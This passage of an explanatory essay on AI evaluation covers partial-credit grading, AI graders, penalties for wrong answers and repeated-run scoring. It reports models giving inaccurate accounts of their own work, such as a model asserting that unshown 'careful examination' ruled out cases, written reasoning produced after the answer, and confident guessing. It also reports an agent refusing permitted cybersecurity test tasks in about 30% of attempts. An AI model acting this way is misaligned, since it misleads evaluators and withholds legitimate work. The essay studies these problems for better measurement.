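Many of the other shortcuts have much less support. In one example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The problem comes from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The model tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, but this didn't rule out other values. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

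Reclassifying conclusive searches as legitimate would change the overall results only slightly. Numerical search and enumeration make up about 16% of flagged solutions in mathematics, 2% in physics and 6% in chemistry, or 11% overall. If all of these searches were conclusive, the flagged rate on HLE would fall from 37% to roughly 33%. Some answers in the other categories may also have had a conclusive check, but recalling a formula or compound usually doesn't rule out other answers.

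### Is guess-and-check an ability?

The six-primes solution raises the broader, disputed question of whether search and checking are part of reasoning or a way around it. Scientists and mathematicians often guess and check, and choosing a promising candidate takes knowledge. Ren and colleagues' figures fit this view. They imply that Claude Opus 4.7 had the right answer in 43% of its flagged solutions and 42% of the others, while GPT-4.1 was right in only 7% of its flagged solutions. Blind guessing can't explain this difference between the models, so Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts must draw on knowledge or skill that GPT-4.1 lacks.

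Some evaluators count reaching answers in these ways as a strength. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research institute Epoch AI, praises xAI's model for "grinding out" solutions to school competition problems. The institute's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* interprets that model's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems that Epoch AI runs, as a sign of better background knowledge and complex computation. This is a narrower claim than one about mathematical reasoning in general. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, defends final-answer contests because a program can mark them reliably and at scale, and treats "final-answer reasoning" as a distinct capability.

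Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, report evidence of both reasoning and guessing. They asked 14 mathematicians to read the full reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 29 FrontierMath attempts, 13 of them successful. One reviewer credited the model with a "mathematician-like sense of curiosity" and a knack for experiments that take little effort and help it make progress. Another complained that, unlike a human mathematician, the model doesn't try to prove what it discovers. On one problem, it formed a correct conjecture and used it without proof to get the right answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions.

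Critics object that a good guess doesn't show that the model could justify the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. In the Putnam study, the strongest models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often recognized their own shortcuts as clearly illogical when shown the steps again. Similarly, models on ProofGrid would reject false steps from their own proofs.

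The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Successful search should count in full if the score is meant to measure how often a model finds the answer to questions like these. If the score is meant to show that the model can derive results, most of the recalled formulas and extrapolated patterns shouldn't count, but the six primes still should.

Most real problems have no answer key, so for practical use it matters most whether the model's own check settles the answer. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that assumed an optimization problem was symmetrical and answered 3081, when the correct answer was 2625. In MathOlympiadEval's inequality problem, a model got the right constant by trying a few special cases, including the symmetrical one. Neither model proved that the cases it considered were enough, so a reader without the key couldn't have told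 from the arguments which answer to trust.

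## Grading the reasoning and giving partial credit

To tell a lucky answer from a well-founded one, a grader has to read the solution and decide how much each part of it is worth. Suppose the flawed proof from the running example, whose fourth line divides by a quantity that could be zero, claims that if x² = xy, then x = y:

1. Assume x² = xy.
2. Then x² − xy = 0.
3. So x(x − y) = 0.
4. Dividing by x gives x − y = 0.
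5. Therefore x = y.

The claim is false when x = 0 and y = 1, because line 4 then divides by zero.

A model checks this proof in five steps. It correctly accepts lines 1 and 2. It then falsely claims that line 3 factorizes the expression wrongly. It correctly points out that line 4 works only if x isn't zero, but falsely adds that x can't be zero. Its verdict is "no", because of the supposed mistake in line 3.

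### Six scores for one response

| Scheme | How it applies here | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The verdict matches the key | 1 |
| Verdict and justification | The verdict is right but the reason is wrong | 0 |
| Step by step | Three of the five steps are right | 0.60 |
| Up to the first error | Two steps come before the first mistake | 0.40 |
| Points rubric | 3 points for the verdict, 7 for the explanation | 0.53 |
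| Milestones | The response makes one of three essential points | 0.33 |

The last two rows assume that a full explanation has three steps: line 4 requires x to be non-zero, nothing rules out x = 0, and the claim fails in that case. The response includes only the first, so it scores 3 + 7/3 ≈ 5.3 points out of 10 under the rubric. If the verdict were worth 7 points and the explanation 3, the same response would score 8.

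The best grading scheme depends on the claim the score has to support. To test whether the model can find flaws in proofs, a grader should require both the correct verdict and the correct reason, so this response would get no credit. Grading only up to the first error makes sense for a long derivation, where everything after a mistake may depend on it. It is less fair here, because the model's correct remark about line 4 doesn't depend on its mistake about line 3.

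Milestones are most useful in long tasks. An agent that has to steal a file from a practice network could earn credit for getting in, even if it never finds the file. But the steps between milestones aren't graded, so this response loses no credit for its false objection to line 3.

### What partial credit gains and costs

Partial credit can reveal progress long before a model completes any tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows its expected score under three of the schemes.

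| Chance of getting each step right | Whole task right | Credit up to the first error | Credit for every right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 23% | 70% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% | 95% |

On a test with 20 such tasks, a model whose accuracy per step improves from 70% to 80% would go from about one pass to two, which could easily be luck. Grading each step shows the improvement more clearly because it gives 200 results instead of 20.

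The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, advises testers to specify what counts as a partially correct answer to an open-ended question, because this gives an early signal that models are getting close to answering correctly. The institute's graders mark each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. The institute also finds it useful to calculate the share of attempted questions that a model answered correctly, which helps separate refusals from failures.

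The same table shows the main drawback of scoring steps. A model that gets 80% of the steps right scores 80% but completes only about one task in nine. For a task that is worthless until finished, such as repairing a program that must run, the step score gives credit to plausible attempts that fail.

Testers must also decide how much a partial answer is worth. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 answers right and 30 partially right, while another gets 50 right and the rest wrong. The first model scores higher only if a partial answer earns more than a third of a mark. Testers can avoid this choice by publishing the share of answers in each category, but then they have no single score for ranking models.

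The *graded response model* estimates the spacing between grades from the data. It extends the item response curves for right/wrong marks by giving each grade k its own threshold, β_k. A test-taker of ability θ earns at least grade k with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))), where α is the item's discrimination, as before. Suppose α = 1, with thresholds of 0 for "partially correct" and 2 for "correct". An AI model with θ = 1 then earns at least partial credit 73% of the time and full credit 27% of the time, so 46% of its answers are partially correct. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use the graded response model to test AI graders in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. In their version, θ is the quality of the text being graded, and each wording of the grading prompt has its own α and thresholds, so they can check whether typos or extra line breaks in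 the prompt make the grader less consistent. The thresholds show how hard each grade is to earn, but not how much a partial answer is worth to a user.

### A step score that penalizes early errors

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, combine step-by-step marking with a penalty for the first error. They wrote 150 mathematics problems and listed the essential steps for each. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each step in a model's solution was valid. The score is

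10 × (share of valid steps) − length penalty − first-error penalty

with a minimum of 0. The length penalty depends on r, the difference between the number of steps in the solution and in the reference solution, divided by the number in the reference. It equals 4re^r, up to a maximum of 3 points, and rises faster for solutions that are too short.

The first-error penalty uses the *hazard*, the chance that a solution with no errors so far goes wrong at the next step. Zheng and colleagues estimated the hazard from the solutions of 14 models, in which first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. A solution loses 5 points if its first error is at step 1, and fewer if it comes later.

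These penalties can cancel most of the credit for correct reasoning. A ten-step solution that reaches the correct answer with only its first step wrong starts with 9 points and loses 5 for the early error. If the reference solution has six steps, the ten-step solution also loses 3 for length and ends with 1 point out of 10. A solution that gets nine routine steps right and then guesses the hard one would lose less for its first error, even though the hard step may have been the whole point of the problem.

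Zheng and colleagues classify a correct answer as a lucky guess if its solution scores 3 or less, and 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) met that criterion. A solution needs at least one invalid step to score that low, because the formula deducts at most 3 points for length alone. But the ten-step example would also count as a lucky guess, so the 6.6% figure depends heavily on the formula.

They also argue that scoring only answers makes models look too good, since the best model earned 5.8 out of 10 for its answers while the average combined score, which weights the process at 70% and the answer at 30%, was 4.36. But this compares the best model with an average. The best combined score was 5.14. Across all 14 models, 996 of 2,100 answers were correct, which gives an average answer score of 4.74, only 0.38 points above the average combined score.

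Three people with degrees in mathematics or related fields scored the same solutions. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with theirs, which means they account for about 41% of the variation in the human scores. Adding the two penalties to plain step marking raised the correlation from 0.637 to 0.642 for Gemini, and from 0.604 to 0.633 for a smaller model trained to imitate it. Some of that small gain came from the study's design, because the human rubric also penalized early errors and repetition, and the researchers had tuned the formula's settings to match human scores.

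A list of essential steps can also make a grader too rigid. Gemini's agreement with the human graders was 0.436 when it had the list and 0.608 when it had only the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Gemini was more likely to accept valid solutions that used different steps when it didn't have the list.

### AI and human graders

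Process grading has to catch unsound solutions with correct answers, and AI graders are especially bad at this. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,001 such solutions from correct solutions to mathematics problems, mostly from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. They removed a necessary fact from the question, deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps or substituted a circular argument, but kept the final answer.

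Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. The table shows how often they marked the flawed solutions below 3.

| Grader | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 78.9% |
| Human participants | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 51.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 25.2% |

Every AI model tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. The largest gap between solving and grading was 73 percentage points, for o1. Sun and colleagues reported a maximum gap of 49 points in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, before the revised version added o1, an older model. The human participants' gap was only six points, because they solved 80.8% of their problems.

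The human results aren't directly comparable, because the 195 participants worked only on the easier problems. They also marked down 17% of the flawless solutions, while no AI model marked down more than 9.5%. Youden's J, which Fiedler applied to AI judges, accounts for both missed flaws and flawless solutions marked down. It is 0.58 for the participants and at least 0.74 for Claude Fable 5. The best AI graders therefore outperformed ordinary adults on this task, but the comparison doesn't show how they would do against expert mathematicians.

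Such errors could change the results of process grading considerably. The made-up model that scores 80 on the proof test has 62 correct verdicts with sound reasoning and 18 with unsound reasoning. Suppose an AI grader accepts 95% of the sound responses, which is within the range the study found for flawless solutions. If it misses flaws at GPT-5's rate, it will report about 68 sound responses. At Claude Fable 5's rate, it will report the correct total of 62, but only because it wrongly accepts three responses and wrongly rejects three others. The human participants' error rates would give 56.

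Training a model specifically to grade doesn't necessarily help. Sun and colleagues tested four specialized grading models, three of which check solutions step by step. The models caught only 41.6% to 67.8% of the flawed solutions.

Some of the graders' apparent mistakes are disagreements about strictness. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop and that he rode 25 miles between stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission but called it minor, as many teachers would. The human participants also detected missing steps at a rate close to chance. But the instructions asked for strict marking, so graders that passed such solutions still failed to follow them.

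Another solution pads a simple problem about cars and trucks with invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the solution merely asserts its answer of 20 trucks. But the solution also mentions that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which is a valid check, so the full marks had some basis, though they were generous.

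A correct answer seems to make AI graders more lenient. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had passed and added one to each final answer without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of the altered solutions. The new answers were themselves errors, so these rejections alone don't show that the correct answers had hidden the original flaws. But when the researchers changed only the models' internal representation of the answer, the models also criticized the reasoning more often. Human experts showed a similar weakness in Recchia and colleagues' study, identifying far fewer errors in arguments about programs when the conclusion was right.

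For each new kind of AI model it evaluates, the AI Security Institute has experts mark 50 answers per question set and compares their marks with those of its AI grader. On its finished question sets, agreement is usually between 0.75 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but it shows how the grader handles correct answers with bad reasoning only if the 50 answers include enough of them. The institute also warns that experts make mistakes and suggests having several of them mark the same answers, because disagreement can reveal a poor grader or unclear instructions.

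### Reasoning written after the answer

Even a perfect grader can mark only what the model wrote. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. But a model can settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) presents evidence that, on some tasks, a simple predictor can infer a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model has written any reasoning.

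How often this happens depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions that mainly required recall, they could decode the final answer from the models' activations long before a monitor could infer it from the text. On difficult GPQA-Diamond questions, the models showed more genuine reasoning. Stopping the models as soon as their activations indicated a confident answer cut the text they wrote by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

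A model that settles on an answer early isn't necessarily guessing. Most adults can say that 7 × 8 = 56 before they can explain why, and a model may likewise have good grounds for an answer that it justifies only afterwards. In such cases, the written steps show that the model can justify its answer, but not how it found it.

Researchers can also test whether each written step affects the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on answers to mathematics questions. An unnecessary step may still be real reasoning, because a model can often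 do without a step that another step repeats or that the model can easily work out again.

Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. Most of o4-mini's written steps affected its answers, yet it did very poorly at writing proofs on ProofGrid.

Unfaithful reasoning can also be hard to detect in a single response. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of models that sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A grader who saw only one response might find its reasoning plausible. Paired questions would expose the inconsistency without anyone judging the explanations.

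Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Process grading should therefore reveal more about how models solve hard problems than how they answer easy ones. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but it is only a tendency.

Poor write-ups cause the opposite error, because a model may reason well but omit a step the grader expects. Outside graders often can't check for this. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. A grader who sees only a summary can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out. Asking the model for the missing step would help, though it might work out the step only when asked.

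### What transcripts reveal about pass rates

For AI agents that use software tools, testers can also look at what the model did. An agent's *transcript* records its instructions, comments and tool calls, and the tools' results. The AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models came from two developers, and the newest model from each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

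Agents could submit as many flags as they liked, so the researchers looked for successful transcripts with only one message from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a fault in the grading. They found none. This rules out correct immediate guesses but not later ones, and some models did submit improbable flags. How much later guessing matters depends on how hard the flags were to guess.

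The transcripts showed a much larger problem in the opposite direction. One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It often entered its refusal in the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore couldn't show whether it could solve the tasks it refused. Excluding the refusals from the pass rate would help only if the model refused easy and hard tasks equally often.

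The researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts, which helps explain why a pass rate might be too low. To find lucky passes, they would need to read the successful attempts just as closely, as Ren and colleagues did when looking for solution hacking. The institute also used a language model to scan some transcripts, including those of solved tasks, for refusals and odd behaviour. That model processed one message at a time, so it could have missed a shortcut that is clear only across several messages.

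## Scoring rules and test designs that make guessing fail

A grader who reads the reasoning can catch some lucky answers. Testers can also discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers or by asking questions that a model will almost never get right by guessing.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong. Guessing is still the better strategy under pass/fail marking, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the mark and "I don't know" has no chance.

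Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that on any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. So if two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will on average outscore the one that abstains. The researchers think this helps explain why models still make up facts.

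They also looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, so it may also score "I don't know" below a wrong answer.

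### A penalty announced in advance

Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, take marks away for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same to models and stating the rule in the prompt. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

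p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

A blind guess on a yes/no item has p = 0.5. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the guess has an expected score of 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is −4. The examiners' right-minus-wrong formula sets t equal to the chance rate, so a blind guess scores 0 on average and any partial knowledge makes guessing worthwhile.

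The table applies these penalties to four imaginary models on the 100-proof test. All four would get 80 right if they had to answer everything.

| Model | Must answer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60, abstains when a guess would lose points | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Knows 60, guesses the other 40 regardless | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Knows 80, confidently wrong about 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
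| Has an 80% chance on every proof and knows it | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

At t = 0.5, the penalty gives all of these models the same chance-corrected score of 60. Higher thresholds separate the model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge from the rest, but they give the same score to the reckless guesser and the model with 20 firm misconceptions, even though the second has more knowledge. A penalty discourages guessing only if the model recognizes that it is guessing, so it doesn't deter a model that judges proofs by their length and is sure of its method.

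### Four frontier models under penalties

Kalai's team tested announced penalties in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and stated the rule as a reward for abstaining. With t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. This creates the same incentives as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3.

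At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the scoring rule in the prompt made abstaining the better choice below 75% confidence. The models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

The team also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With GPT-5 and no announced rule, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but it lowers a pass/fail score by seven points. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's score rises from 5% to 28%.

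Kalai and colleagues report that when the scoring rule was announced, double-checking improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker support, because in that test a model whose two answers disagreed picked the better one instead of abstaining. The results with a real penalty are a fairer test, although a penalty favours double-checking even when the model isn't told about it. In that case, GPT-5's score rose from 5% to 28%. Announcing the penalty also lets the model adjust. Without double-checking, GPT-5 scored 5% when it wasn't told that each error loses a point, and 18% when it was.

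### Knowledge or willingness to answer

When wrong answers lose marks, a model's score depends on both how much it knows and how readily it answers. This is a serious drawback when testers want to measure the most a model can do. For example, if they are testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a low score caused by caution would be falsely reassuring, because a user might tell the model to guess.

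Plain accuracy has the same problem when the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule, because some models then abstain much more than others. The table shows results for the four models without the double-checking. The wrong and unanswered shares were calculated by subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong | No answer | Right, told to always answer | Score, told that errors cost 1 point |
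|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% | 14% |

With no scoring rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 37% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answers 49%. When both have to answer, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4, so most of the original difference was in willingness to answer, not knowledge.

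Testers can deal with the objection by reporting two scores. One comes from a run in which the model must answer every question, and it measures how much the model can get right. The other comes from a run with an announced penalty for wrong answers, and it measures how well the model distinguishes its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

Two smaller OpenAI models show why both are useful. With no rule stated, o4-mini got 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

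When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the question set, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra ones were right. That is low enough to show that abstaining had mostly been the right choice, but much higher than blind guessing would achieve on questions about names and dates. GPT-5-mini must have had some partial knowledge that didn't show when it abstained, which is what an evaluator looking for the upper limit of its ability would want to find.

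The choice of the threshold t is somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty for an error depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest testing at several thresholds. They also concede that leaving the rule unstated is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

### Scoring probabilities and eliminations

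Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend penalties for wrong answers and two other scoring methods from education research. They note that such methods are rare in human exams, partly because they may make students anxious, a concern they don't have about LLMs.

In *probability scoring*, the test-taker says how likely each option is to be right. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error. On a yes/no item, it can be written as

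1 − 4(1 − p)²

where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that says 50% earns 0 whichever answer is right. One that claims certainty earns 1 if it is right and −3 if it is wrong, so a coin flip presented as a certainty has an expected score of −1, exactly as under the penalty with t = 0.75. A model that is right 80% of the time does best by saying 80%, which earns it 0.36 on average. Claiming certainty would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if honest probabilities give the best expected score.

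Probability scoring uses more information than a threshold, which treats 76% confidence the same as 99%. It also doesn't require choosing t. But it does require usable probabilities, and a model that can answer correctly may not be able to give an accurate confidence level.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that reads the probabilities directly from the model's output and treats "I don't know" as one of the options. In its standard form, it is

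(probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. In one of Burns's examples, two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%, so accuracy would treat them alike. The model that puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know" scores −0.19, while the one that puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know" scores 0.12.

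Burns adapted 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA, to this score and tested six open models. On half of the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero. The best model's highest score was 0.19, on a benchmark where its accuracy was 67.8%. Burns takes the negative scores as a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

That reading goes too far, because the score is also low when a model is honestly unsure. A model that assigns 60% to the right option and 40% to the wrong ones on every question is always right if the grader takes its top choice, yet it scores only 0.2. The rule is also not proper. On a yes/no item, a model that is 70% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports 70%, and 0.4 if it claims to be certain. Burns acknowledges that the rule is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, not accurate probabilities as proper rules do. But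 a score that rewards exaggerated confidence is poorly suited to discouraging overconfidence. The six models also had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

*Elimination scoring* asks the test-taker to cross out wrong options until it is unsure. Suppose each wrong option crossed out on a four-option question earns 1 point and crossing out the right one loses 3. Crossing out one option at random has an expected score of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0. A model that can rule out two options and then stops gets 2 of the 3 available points. If it then crosses out one of the remaining two at random, it loses a point on average (½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1).

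Elimination scoring handles partial knowledge much better than the correction for guessing, which would score the same model as if it knew a third of the answers. But it has no advantage on yes/no items, where crossing out "yes" is the same as answering "no" and the method becomes the penalty with t = 0.5.

### Answers that are hard to guess

A penalty for wrong answers works by influencing whether the model answers or abstains. Testers who want every question answered can instead choose questions whose answers are hard to guess. Answers in Epoch AI's FrontierMath are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and the benchmark's guidelines for problem writers allow at most about a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the mathematics.

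The same mathematics can often be tested with a question that is easy to guess or one that is nearly impossible to guess. Someone flipping a coin has an even chance of correctly answering "Is 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime?", but would have to come up with 193,707,721 if the question asked for the smallest prime factor.

For existing multiple-choice tests, Balepur and colleagues suggest removing the options and asking for a short answer. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these best describes...?", and it makes marking harder because a grader must recognize different wordings of the same answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Where the options have to stay, testers can show a model the options without the question. If it scores above chance, the options contain clues that let a model pick the right answer without reading the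 question.

A model may be able to make an educated guess at an answer that nobody could guess blindly. On FrontierMath, for example, o3-mini-high made conjectures that it didn't prove. A 1% limit on the chance of guessing correctly therefore makes the score good evidence that the model did substantial relevant work, but not that it could justify every step.

### Answers that come with evidence

For some questions, the tester can demand a *witness*, a piece of evidence that settles the answer and is easy to check. If the model's answer is that a program has a bug, the tester can require an input that makes the program fail. The grader runs the program on that input and doesn't have to judge the model's explanation.

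The numbers x = 0 and y = 1 show where the flawed proof that x² = xy implies x = y goes wrong. They make the first three lines true and the fourth, x − y = 0, false. A program can check this by substitution. A model that wrongly blamed line 3 could not provide such numbers, because none make line 2 true and line 3 false.

Usually only one of the two verdicts has a witness, meaning a single example that proves it, such as an input that makes a buggy program fail. No single input can prove that a program is correct, so a model that labels every program correct would still get the correct ones right without giving evidence. Testers can avoid this by scoring only the programs that have bugs and requiring a failing input for each. A model that never reports a bug then scores 0, and so does one that reports bugs everywhere but can't demonstrate them. The score then doesn't measure whether a model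 can identify correct programs, which testers would have to measure separately, for example by asking for a formal proof.

Even a valid witness doesn't show that the model understands the fault. A model that can run the program could try thousands of random inputs until one caused a crash. It would then have good grounds to report a bug, but it might not know the cause. Some faults also have no such witness. For example, a proof can skip an essential argument even though the theorem and every line of the proof are true, so there is no counterexample to find.

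SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark, includes flawed problems for which a model gets credit only if it describes the flaw in words. An invented example is a problem that asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, because 3 and 4 add up to less than 8. A model that always calculates an answer will fail. A model that has learned to flag trick questions might reply that the problem is faulty, but it also fails unless it can say why.

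These items also distinguish "I don't know", which is about the model, from "this has no answer", which is a claim about the problem and may be right or wrong. Under a penalty, both responses score the same. The items' weakness is that, as in *FindTheFlaws*, a grader must decide whether the model's description matches the recorded flaw.

### Passing every run

If the questions must stay in yes/no form, testers can ask each one several times and give credit only if the model is right every time. A coin flipper would get a question right four times in a row with probability (½)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. Seven runs bring that chance below 1%. With four-option questions, random guessing falls below 1% after four runs.

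The table shows what different models would score on the proof test, assuming that guesses are independent from run to run.

| Model | One run | Any of four runs | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60, flips a coin on 40 | 80% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Knows 80, always wrong about 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every proof in every run | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

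When guesses are random, the strict rule gives a score of 62.5, close to the 60 answers the model knows. Unlike the correction for guessing, it also gives the model with firm misconceptions full credit for the 80 answers it knows. But repeating the questions, however many times, doesn't remove a consistent bias, because the model that always answers "no" gets every flawed proof right all four times.

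That is a practical problem, because real models often repeat their wrong answers, as Althoubi's experiments showed. Asking the same question again adds nothing if the tester sets the model to produce the same output every time. Changing the question between runs helps more, as long as the right answer changes too, as it does with paired items.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated runs with changes to the question. The benchmark, built mainly by Google DeepMind, has 544 simple prompts in families of four. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it is consistently right across repeated runs and closely related prompts.

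The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single responses right, and all five passed every family under the lenient rule, which allowed four tries. Under the strict rule, these five passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the steadiest model to 80.1 for the least steady.

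Most of that gap probably isn't due to guessing. The answer to the neon-sign question is a sequence of five colours, which a model would almost never guess, so a model that gets it right three times out of four can presumably do the task but sometimes slips. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. When blind guesses almost never succeed, the strict rule measures reliability and can badly understate what a model can do. For example, the imaginary model with an 80% chance of getting each proof right on any attempt passes only 41% of them under this rule.

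Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts likely to expose such slips. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to most people. Their results are good evidence that leading models still fail unpredictably on some very easy questions, but they don't show how often this happens on easy questions in general.

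## What rewarding only the final answer teaches a model

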